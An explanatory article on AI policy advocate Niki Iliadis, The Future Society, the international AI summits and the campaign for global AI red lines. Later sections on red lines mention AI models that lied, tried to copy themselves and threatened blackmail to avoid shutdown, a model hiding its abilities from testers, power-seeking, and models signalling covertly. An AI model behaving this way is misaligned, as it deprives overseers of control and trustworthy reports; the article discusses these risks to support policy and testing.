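# Niki Iliadis on international AI governance and the AI summits

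## Who Niki Iliadis is and where she works

Niki Iliadis directs work on the global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at The Future Society, a non-profit AI policy institute founded in 2014. She takes the institute's proposals to intergovernmental bodies such as the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and oversees the Athens Roundtable, its recurring conference on AI and the rule of law. She was also a lead organizer of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

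Her best-known position is that promises by AI companies are not enough, and that states need to agree on limits they can enforce. On 22 September 2025, the day the campaign launched, she told reporters that the long term would require more than "voluntary pledges", The Verge Today reported. She was speaking of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. She said these policies "fall short for real enforcement." Unless a law makes such a policy binding, the company that wrote it also judges whether it has complied, and can rewrite it. Her reported point was about the long term, which leaves room for pledges as an interim step.

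### Career

Before joining The Future Society, Iliadis managed the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence in the UK Parliament. All-party groups are informal bodies of members from both Houses, with no power to pass or amend laws. This one gathered evidence on the economic, social and ethical effects of AI and used it to try to shape national policy, according to her staff biography, The Future Society's *Niki Iliadis*. She holds a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in public management from the London School of Economics.

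Her profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Niki Iliadis*, lists several other employers but doesn't give their order. She worked on impact measurement for IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, and on the gap between policy and its implementation for the Centre for Public Impact. She also did geopolitical research for Strategy International and worked on US-Greek diplomacy for the US embassy.

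Iliadis has held at least three posts at The Future Society. The Federation of American Scientists' undated biography, *Niki Iliadis*, describes her as a senior AI policy researcher who supported national AI policies and global governance initiatives, with a research interest in what AI means for children. Her OECD profile lists her as director of AI and the rule of law, responsible for the Athens Roundtable and the institute's policy work in the United States. She now leads the international governance portfolio, which shifted her main audience from Washington to intergovernmental organisations. The Future Society still listed her in that post in August 2026.

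None of the three biographies includes dates for these moves. Both the profile from her time as rule-of-law director and the current one list about eight years of experience in technology policy, so that figure does not help much in dating them. The staff biography also lists a seat on an expert working group on innovation and commercialisation at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

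### The Future Society and how it works

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded The Future Society and first ran it from within the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the OECD's speaker biography *Nicolas Miailhe*. The biography lists the institute's fields as global governance of AI, responsible AI for development, and AI and the rule of law. By April 2025, the institute's executive director was Nicolas Moës, an economist who had worked on the drafting of the European Union's AI Act, according to SCAI's conference page *Nicolas MOES* (2025).

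The programme has since narrowed towards severe risks. The Future Society now describes its international work as building agreement on red lines, improving how AI incidents are reported and handled across borders, and helping governments adopt rules for powerful AI systems. These governments are mainly "middle powers", countries with diplomatic weight but without AI industries like those of the United States or China.

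As a think tank, the institute has no formal authority, so it tries to influence governments in other ways. It responds to official consultations. For example, it commented on the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries negotiated in their Hiroshima process, and urged US agencies to require outside audits of general-purpose AI systems. It also runs its own consultations, the first of which was a seven-month online civic debate whose report it released at the European Parliament in 2018. It brings together officials and experts who might not otherwise meet, as at a roundtable on global AI governance in Dubai, and builds coalitions such as the one behind the red lines campaign. It sometimes helps with drafting too. It commented on a draft United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI and announced that the later text reflected its feedback. That is the institute's own assessment,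 and its influence on anyone's decisions can't be judged from a list of submissions, which only shows how often it took part.

Rwanda's national AI policy is firmer evidence, because the government itself named the institute as a contributor. In *The National AI Policy* (2023), the Ministry of ICT and Innovation says it drafted the policy with the country's utilities regulator, and that they had support from The Future Society, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Rwanda and a German development programme. The consultation included surveys, interviews and eight workshops attended by more than 120 people. The policy makes 14 recommendations in six areas: skills, computing infrastructure, data, public-sector adoption, private-sector adoption and ethical guidelines. An implementation plan assigns each activity to a lead institution. The cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023.

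This was mostly a plan for economic development. It aimed to make Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab", and its safeguards were largely ethical guidelines and a stronger regulator, which are far from international prohibitions on dangerous AI. The policy also called for a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry within the first year. In June 2026 the cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency that builds on the policy. The New Times' *Govt to set up national artificial intelligence agency* called it the country's first institution dedicated to AI, so either the planned office never opened or it did not count as an institution in its own right.

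It is unclear how much of this was Iliadis's work. Her biography as a senior researcher mentions more than one national AI policy but doesn't name any country.

### A course for judges

Much of the institute's earlier work concerned courts, and its largest product in that area was an online course with UNESCO. Prateek Sibal, who led UNESCO's AI work with the judiciary, said at the Internet Governance Forum session *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021) that the idea came from the 2020 Athens Roundtable. UNESCO had by then trained some 23,000 judges, prosecutors and other court professionals on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, so it already had an audience for the course.

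A Brazilian case from the same session shows why judges might want such training. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge, described VICTOR, a tool then on trial at Brazil's Supreme Court. The court hears an appeal only if the case has wider social relevance, and VICTOR sorted appeals by that test. It took about five seconds to sort an appeal, which had taken staff 44 minutes. Ferrari welcomed the help, since Brazil had around 80 million pending lawsuits, some of them decades old. But the parties did not know that the court had used the tool, so they could not contest it. A civil servant had to approve each suggestion, but this did not reassure Ferrari, since people tend to trust a machine's answer because it looks scientific.

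UNESCO's *AI and the Rule of Law* (2022), the course leaflet, defines the rule of law as a principle under which everyone, including the state, is accountable to public laws that are equally enforced and independently adjudicated. The course built six modules on this definition. The first three introduced digital change in justice systems, the adoption of AI by courts, and online courts. The other three covered algorithmic bias in judicial decisions, human rights, and the ethics and governance of AI for court professionals. Participants watched lectures, worked through cases and took short assessments, and UNESCO planned versions in seven languages. The course deliberately left out how AI might change the substance of the law, such as who is liable when a driverless car kills someone. Benes Aldana, president of the US National Judicial College, had named that liability question at the 2021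 session as one that would test judges.

According to The Future Society, over 4,400 people from more than 140 countries registered for the pilot. Registering for a free online course takes little effort, and the figure does not show how many people finished or what they did differently in court afterwards. A UNESCO official later put participation in the first run at close to 6,000, in remarks transcribed in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, but he was speaking from memory and may have counted over a longer period. In 2026, UNESCO and Oxford launched a newer course, which takes about 18 hours and covers decisions such as whether to admit AI-generated evidence, according to *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI* from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

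Miailhe, not Iliadis, spoke for The Future Society when UNESCO presented the original course. Iliadis's staff page lists the course among related resources, but this does not prove that she wrote any of it.

### The Athens Roundtable, from courtrooms to frontier AI

Of the institute's work, the conference that the course grew out of is the most closely tied to Iliadis. The Future Society founded it with IEEE SA and ELONtech, a European observatory on law and new technologies. At the first meeting, in Athens in September 2019, about 80 people from law firms, business and government discussed whether AI tools in legal settings worked as intended and whether the people operating them were competent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019). The 2020 edition was held online and drew more than 700 attendees, according to the European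 Parliamentary Research Service (2021). By then the conference's mission had widened to include AI in government and industry, still approached through legal systems and compliance.

In December 2022 the Roundtable moved to the European Parliament in Brussels. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, and the focus had shifted to making AI law work in practice. The European Commission's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* lists enforcement, compliance and the measurement of AI systems among the topics on the agenda. A working group linked to the conference wrote a manifesto on enforcing law in the age of AI.

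ChatGPT had come out the day before that meeting opened. A year later, the fifth edition, in Washington, took up generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Lawmakers now had a larger place in the meeting, which had begun with legal practitioners. A press release, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023), announced speakers including Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, and Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament. Five members of the US Congress took part, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023).

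The sixth edition was held at the OECD in Paris in December 2024, with accountability as its theme. Infocom (2024) reported that Dimitris Papastergiou, the Greek minister for digital governance, argued there that the power of AI should reach everyone and not be concentrated in a few hands. The seventh, in London on 4 December 2025, drew 140 participants and opened with a discussion of what the most capable systems could do and how governments were responding. Closed sessions on unacceptable risks and serious incidents followed, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). Speakers included staff from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and NATO. The advance programme, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), still touched on the courts by including the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers.

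Both the early and later meetings dealt with enforcement. In 2019 the participants asked how to hold a court's software to ethical standards, and by 2022 they were asking how to make companies obey AI statutes. In 2025 the agenda extended the question to systems whose failures could cross borders, where no single court or regulator has full jurisdiction. Iliadis's complaint about company pledges is consistent with this shift, although the conference reports do not show how much of it she was responsible for.

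### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments had meanwhile begun their own series of AI summits. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, four weeks before the Washington Roundtable. Its main result was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration prohibited nothing and created no duty that a state could enforce against a company. The summit also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report, and the British government launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the summit.

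The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to specifying limits. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a framework for judging severe risks, with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty organisations eventually signed. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU separately promised to identify risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's site.

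The company promise is strong on paper because it includes a condition for stopping. But each company sets its own thresholds and measures its own models against them, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking the promise. The ministers' promise could have supplied common thresholds, but the ministers only promised to identify them. The OECD article counts Seoul among efforts that represent "important progress" but remain fragmented, often voluntary, and unevenly backed by clear definitions and enforcement.

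Iliadis's remark of September 2025 applies to Seoul by implication, because the commitments asked companies to write the kind of policy she called too weak. She was talking about such policies in general, though, and was not assessing the Seoul summit, let alone Bletchley. The institute's work documents the next two summits, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, more fully.

### Which views are hers

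Iliadis has published few texts under her name alone. One, *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance*, is a November 2024 invitation to a livestream of that year's Roundtable. Her OECD profile also lists an October 2023 article on the Roundtable and the gap between AI governance and the rule of law. Her staff page links to about two dozen publications and announcements, including consultation responses, conference reports and explainers on red lines, but lists no authors for them.

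What Iliadis told reporters or signed alone expresses her own views. When she co-authors a text, she commits to its argument, but the text doesn't show which parts began with her. Unsigned texts give The Future Society's position, even when they cover the portfolio she runs. Conference reports are even less direct evidence of her views, because they collect points raised by participants who disagree with one another. The OECD states on its site that posts express their authors' opinions and not necessarily its own, so publication there does not mean the OECD endorses them.

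## The Paris summit consultation and its results

France hosted the third AI summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Beforehand, Make.org, a French online consultation platform, asked citizens what the summit should achieve, and The Future Society asked experts. Their partners were the French institutions Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute and the National Digital Council. The consultation and the scorecard that followed it are The Future Society's institutional work, but Iliadis is a named author of the next step, a survey of civil society organisations published in April 2025.

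### The citizens' part

The public consultation ran online from 16 September to 4 November 2024. It asked one question, also the title of Make.org's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). Participants could submit proposals and vote for, against or neutral on other people's. The 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502, and cast 121,325 votes.

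Make.org then put proposals with more than 60% of votes in favour into a "consensus zone", and those with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against into a "controversy zone". To exclude borderline cases, the analysts raised the consensus threshold to 63% in favour. For controversy, they required less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. They grouped similar proposals, which left 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

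The largest group of popular proposals, 34 in all, called for monitoring the spread of AI and keeping it under human control. Another 27 proposals would limit AI to certain uses and sectors, with restrictions in areas such as recruitment and arms. Twenty called for common ethics and global governance, including regular reports on AI like those of the UN's climate panel. Participants also liked the idea of using AI to help doctors diagnose disease or to predict natural disasters.

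The organisers called the general attitude "constructive vigilance". Participants accepted AI where it had shown its value and people could manage the risks, but did not want it everywhere. In the votes on public services, for example, gradual use of AI to simplify paperwork and assist staff was popular, while automation that might replace staff was controversial. A complete ban on AI was also controversial.

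The participants chose to take part, so the percentages describe only them, not the public of any country. Make.org compared their gender and age with figures for the French population, an odd comparison for a consultation that its organisers presented as worldwide. Even a perfect match would not make the participants representative, because people who spend time on an AI consultation probably have stronger views on AI than others of the same age and gender.

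Each validated proposal also received only about 240 votes on average, as the average participant voted about ten times. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, twice the gap between the 60% and 63% thresholds. A consultation like this is useful for collecting ideas and finding which ones meet little resistance among people who care about the subject, but it can't measure how many citizens want a given policy.

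### The experts' part and the 55% score

The Future Society consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. It asked them practical questions, such as how to carry out a proposal and who would coordinate it. The consultation produced 15 proposed deliverables for the summit, separate from the 15 popular ideas in the citizens' report.

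The consultation had five priority areas. On global governance, participants wanted international scientific cooperation on AI risks and a real role for civil society and the Global South. On safety standards, they wanted clear thresholds for oversight and a public report card on whether AI companies had kept their commitments. The education proposals included a worldwide programme in AI and critical thinking and a task force on disruption to jobs. For the environment, they proposed efficiency standards and a "GreenAI Leaderboard". The fifth area was AI in the public interest, especially in healthcare, climate work and the fight against disinformation.

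On 28 February 2025, 17 days after the summit closed, The Future Society published a scorecard in which it rated implementation of the recommendations at 55%. This figure is hard to interpret without the marking scheme. It can't be a simple count of the 15 deliverables, since eight would be 53% and nine would be 60%, and half marks for partial progress don't produce 55% either. Quarter marks could, with a total of 8.25 out of 15. So could a longer list, with 11 of 20 recommendations implemented, for example.

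A government can announce or launch something in 17 days, but nobody can tell by then whether it works, which also limits what "implemented" can mean. The grader had helped to run the consultation, so it had an interest in showing that the summit's French organisers had listened. Even a fair grade would not prove that the consultation influenced them, because they may have planned some of the same initiatives anyway. Iliadis's staff page at The Future Society lists the survey among her related resources but not the scorecard, and there is no good reason to credit the 55% to her.

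Some of the successes are easy to identify. Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025), in *10 AI Governance Priorities*, the survey paper that Iliadis co-authored, credit the summit with observatories on AI and work, an AI Energy Score Leaderboard and the Current AI foundation. The first two resemble the proposals on jobs and energy. Current AI, which funds AI in the public interest, started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*

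None of these initiatives obliges an AI company to make its models safer. Jeanmaire and colleagues wrote that major risks would probably remain unchecked without enforceable mechanisms. The summit's closing statement concentrates on the public interest, digital divides and sustainable development (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). When the news site Transformer leaked the statement before the summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" (Transformer, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed.

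Fifty-eight countries endorsed the statement, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse it. The British government said the text was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that heavy regulation would hold back innovation.

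A score of 55% is compatible with these verdicts. If an energy leaderboard and a check on companies' safety promises each count as one item, a summit can score above 50% and still leave out what its critics cared about most.

### The survey of 44 organisations

The survey began at an official side event on 11 February, the summit's second day. Seven organisations ran it, including The Future Society, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique and Wikimedia France. After hearing the results of the consultation, 61 participants used a live polling tool to name gaps in AI governance and propose ways to fill them. The organisers condensed the answers into 15 priorities.

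The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique then merged the 15 options into 10 to make voting easier, and sent the list through civil society networks from 15 to 25 February. Forty-four organisations responded anonymously, describing themselves as civil society groups, think tanks or academic institutions. Each ranked the ten options, with 10 points for first place, 9 for second and so on. The final scores are averages across all respondents.

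| Priority, as ranked in the survey by Jeanmaire and colleagues | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines for certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits of general-purpose AI, with penalties for broken safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Crisis management frameworks and rapid-response protocols | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including from the Global South | 4.73 |
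| Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| Large "AI for Good" collaborations | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

The ten averages add up to 48.82. They would add up to 55 if every organisation had ranked all ten options, so some organisations left options out. The total would be about the same if all 44 had skipped their bottom three options, or if 18 had ranked only five and the rest all ten. An unranked option apparently earned zero points, so a low average can mean that many organisations ranked an option near the bottom or didn't rank it at all.

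Jeanmaire and colleagues call these averages "consensus" scores, but an average rank does not measure agreement. Red lines would score about 7.25 if nearly every organisation put them third or fourth, and 7.27 if 32 organisations put them first and the other 12 left them out. Readers would need to see the spread of the rankings to distinguish these cases.

The wording of the options also makes the rankings harder to interpret. The red lines option did not specify which systems to prohibit, so two organisations could both rank it first with different bans in mind. The audit option combined audits for bias and transparency with penalties for companies that break safety commitments, and a respondent might have wanted only the audits or only the penalties.

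The authors acknowledge that the sample is modest and can't represent all of civil society, and they fairly describe the ranking as a starting point for discussion. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim "overwhelming consensus" for legally binding measures, which 44 self-selected organisations and a table of averages can't establish. It is safer to conclude that the organisations that responded tended to rank enforcement above new research, development projects and further summits.

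Regular summits ranked last of the ten options, although the idea for the survey came out of a summit. The paper warns against treating low-ranked options as unimportant, since all ten had already passed earlier rounds. It still appears to see a use for summits, because it addresses its first set of requests to the next one.

### What New Delhi delivered

Jeanmaire and colleagues expected India to host that summit in November 2025. They asked its organisers to set up technical working groups on red lines and risk thresholds, and to check and publicly report whether earlier safety commitments had been kept. They also wanted crisis protocols that specify when governments should intervene, verification methods that work across borders, and fair representation for civil society.

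The summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. Its declaration does not address the first three of these requests. It covers access to AI resources, economic growth, trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency (AI Impact Summit, 2026). In most of these areas the signatories "take note" of a voluntary charter, platform or set of principles. The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration, whereas Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and six in the Paris statement. Counting words is a crude method, but the safety content of these texts also declined.

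Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve their testing of those systems in under-represented languages and cultures. Both promises can help governments understand AI's effect on jobs or its reliability outside English. Unlike the companies' Seoul commitments, neither promise includes a condition for stopping.

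The other two requests fared somewhat better. The declaration recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that could help countries test systems in comparable ways. Civil society could attend the summit, which was open to the public. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000. But attendance alone did not let civil society set the agenda, and only states and international organisations endorsed the declaration.

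Red lines came up at the summit, but not in the declaration. On 18 February the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held a session with governments and experts on a multilateral agreement to enforce them, according to IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines*. Asianet Newsable reported that at a separate event Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, complained that the word safety "keeps missing from the title" of these meetings and feared it was missing from their agenda too.

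The Future Society took part in the summit and published its takeaways, which Iliadis's staff page lists among her related resources. Brookings names The Future Society among the groups that led conversations there on safety, governance and evaluation. These discussions mostly showed that evaluators struggle to measure what new models can do, because models now reach top scores on existing tests. That complicates the survey's second priority, because an independent auditor needs tests that still work.

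### The case for the turn to development

There is a serious argument that the New Delhi summit improved the series. Singh and colleagues argue that countries can legitimately organise international cooperation around getting AI to people who lack it, without waiting until safety has been dealt with. Most countries will never build a frontier model. They have to choose which systems to buy, find out whether these work in local languages, and work out how to avoid depending on a few foreign companies for computing power.

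One product of the summit, the Global AI Impact Commons, collects examples of AI already in use so that other countries can copy them. It includes Adalat AI, a tool in Indian courtrooms that African countries are now piloting. Singh and colleagues say the tool can be used in these countries because they share India's common-law tradition and it needs only modest resources. They also suggest that the collection include failures, since listing only successes would mislead the governments that use it.

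The New Delhi Declaration also drew far more support than its predecessors. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported endorsements from 88 countries and organisations just after the summit closed. The total later rose to 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, whereas only about ten countries had endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The signatories included China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, the last two of which had not signed in Paris.

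Nidhi Singh, the Carnegie India collection's lead author, went further on a Carnegie India podcast, rejecting the idea that the summit had left safety and frontier risks behind. India's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing systems in the Global South. The proposal seems to have become the Trusted AI Commons in the declaration, without the word "safety". Officials did work on safety, but they called for little of it in the declaration they agreed on.

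The argument for inclusiveness is strong in itself, and the Paris consultation offers it some support, since participants liked medical and disaster-warning uses of AI. Jeanmaire and colleagues quote Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a governance centre at the National Law University in Delhi, on why representation also matters for safety. She argues that developers often build AI in rich countries for use in poorer ones, where people best understand the harm it can do.

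The number of signatures is weaker evidence, because the declaration committed countries to almost nothing and was therefore easy to sign. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, yet his government endorsed the declaration. Broad participation may make binding rules more legitimate if states ever negotiate them, but they did not begin to do so in New Delhi. The outcome was a setback for the organisations that had put red lines and audits at the top of the survey.

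### Geneva and after

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Safety is therefore an official aim again, alongside a development goal similar to that of the New Delhi summit. Events before the summit will include consultations open to civil society, so groups like The Future Society can press their requests again.

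According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations and expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Singh and colleagues want Switzerland to open talks on a CERN-like institution that would independently audit AI models for countries that can't afford their own testing. Their proposal is similar to the audits that ranked second in the survey. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

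In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the summits' long-term effect is limited because each host still largely chooses its own agenda and there is no permanent secretariat. No standing body tracks commitments from one host to the next, which helps explain why the request to check past promises produced no result in New Delhi. They propose a more durable secretariat, two tracks of participation and separate technical meetings, so that work on frontier AI can continue while the public summits grow.

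## The campaign for international red lines on AI

Civil society groups had ranked legally binding red lines first in the survey after the Paris summit. Seven months later, Iliadis helped launch a campaign for them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines opened on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), were the lead organisers. Their organisations ran the launch with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

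The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a statement of a few paragraphs. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the agreement to build on existing frameworks and company commitments, and to hold every developer of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The organisers justify the short deadline by the pace of the technology, citing forecasts that AI systems could become able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the median estimate.

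More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). By July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The scientists from AI companies signed as individuals. An article reposted by Creative Collaboration, *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), counted Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatory organisations, but neither is on the campaign's list. The list does include Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large AI models.

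At the launch briefing where she criticised companies' scaling policies, Iliadis also told reporters that an independent global institution "with teeth" would eventually have to define, monitor and enforce the red lines, according to Field and Welle's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* (The Verge, 2025). Segerie made a more modest case for agreement, saying that countries that can't settle what they want to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do."

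Iliadis's institution would do three jobs that the campaign's FAQ divides among several bodies. In the FAQ, states agree on the prohibitions in a treaty, national regulators license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report a state to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone itself. A body modelled on it would have less enforcement power than Iliadis's phrase suggests, unless the treaty gave it more.

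### Rules for people and rules for systems

The Future Society explained the reasoning behind the campaign in a three-part series. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, summarizes the series. Both are better evidence of the institute's position than of Iliadis's own. Kathrin Gardhouse presented the series at a public talk, according to the event page *What are redlines, why do they matter*.

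The series distinguishes between two kinds of prohibition. A use red line forbids people to use AI for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance in public spaces. The law binds whoever deploys the system, which may still be capable of the prohibited use. A behavioural red line restricts how the system is designed. For example, an AI agent must be designed never to track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asks it to keep the house safe and watching the street would help.

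Use red lines and behavioural red lines need different enforcement. The World Economic Forum (2025) had already observed that governments would typically enforce use red lines through penalties after a violation, as they do with other limits on human conduct. Behavioural red lines might also need design requirements beforehand. The OECD.AI post explains that fines and prison sentences may address some harms, but they can't deter an event after which people have permanently lost control of a system. In July 2026, Iliadis discussed the evidence for this concern as the guest on *Red Lines* (2026), a Foreign Policy podcast episode about AI models that had lied, tried to copy themselves and threatened blackmail to avoid being shut off.

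Some of the campaign's examples fit neither description. Under "AI behaviors" it lists a ban on developing systems *capable* of replicating themselves without human authorisation. A system could have that ability and never use it, so a ban on the ability is stricter than a ban on the act. It may also be easier to check. Testers can ask a model to copy itself and see whether it can, provided it doesn't hide the ability, but no number of tests can show that it will never do so unasked.

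### Defining a line that someone can test

Regulators can enforce a red line only if they can tell when a system has crossed it. The post recommends starting with two boundaries, one around clearly acceptable behaviour and one around clearly unacceptable behaviour. Experts would then work through the cases in between until little ambiguity remains.

The post's difficult example is power-seeking, meaning a system "unduly increasing its power and influence". Suppose a company asks an AI agent to finish a large calculation by morning, and the agent rents extra computers. It has gained resources, but for the user's purpose and perhaps within its budget. The post suggests a more exact test, which is whether an action gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future." That removes the need to guess at motives. However, renting computers for a year or installing a useful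 program might still count, depending on what "substantially" means.

Self-replication is easier, because it involves an identifiable event. Testers can put a model in a sealed environment, give it access to its own files and see whether a working copy starts running on another machine without anyone's approval. Some cases still need a ruling, such as when an agent opens a second session of the same model through its developer's normal service, which creates another worker but copies no files.

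The post's definition of self-replication also covers a system that improves itself without approval, and that part is much less clear. Developers already use AI to write code and train new models. A rule would have to specify how much of that work a human must direct, and whether a person who approves every change without reading it counts as directing it.

### Who has to prove what

Once policymakers have defined a line, the explainers put the burden of proof on the developer. Before deployment, it must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system will stay within the line. If it can't, it must redesign the system. Leading Chinese and Western scientists had taken a similar position in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS's 2024 meeting in Beijing.

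Ordinary testing is weak evidence for such a case, because some users search for failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 attempts. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting that help at least once, and someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance. The post therefore argues that developers must show safe behaviour for essentially all inputs, including those meant to trick the system.

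According to the post, current developers probably cannot do this for many systems based on large language models, because nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to make high-confidence promises about them. Better understanding might also reveal that the models are unsafe, since they learn by imitating people, who do not always behave safely.

The post argues that this is no reason to lower the standard. Nuclear regulators require operators to prove an extremely low chance of failure before a plant opens, even if an applicant doesn't yet know how to build one that safe. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, made the same point at the launch, saying companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

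This answer is consistent, but it makes the proposal far more demanding than it first appears. The campaign describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Yet a ban on helping to make biological weapons, combined with a duty to prove that no prompt can ever produce such help, might keep most current chatbots off the market. That depends largely on what counts as proof. The Beijing scientists would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations" as well as quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Developers could try to meet the empirical standard today, but some risk would remain that a determined user could obtain the banned help.

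### What 76 experts could agree on

The Future Society tested these ideas in a closed session at the London edition of the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks governments should never permit and how they could enforce a ban. The experts came from governments, safety institutes, frontier AI companies, universities and civil society. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts their answers into seven domains. The table gives one proposal from each domain and an obstacle that participants raised.

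| Domain | A red line participants discussed | An obstacle they named |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities | Proving that a system caused a particular psychological harm |
| Loss of control | No models that update themselves in real time without human control | Any threshold looks arbitrary, because AI already helps to improve AI |
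| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | No answers that help people develop such weapons | Rivalry between major powers, and the military value of the weapons |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No deployment of models that can communicate through hidden signals | None listed separately |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a human | Countries fear the cost of adopting AI slowly |
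| Autonomous weapons and escalation | No attacks on people without meaningful human control | Checking whether the human only rubber-stamps the decision |
| Human rights and justice | No AI that decides criminal sentences | Companies may invoke trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision |

The report states that these proposals gathered notable support but "do not represent full consensus". Participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them, so readers can't tell whether government officials or only campaigners backed a given proposal.

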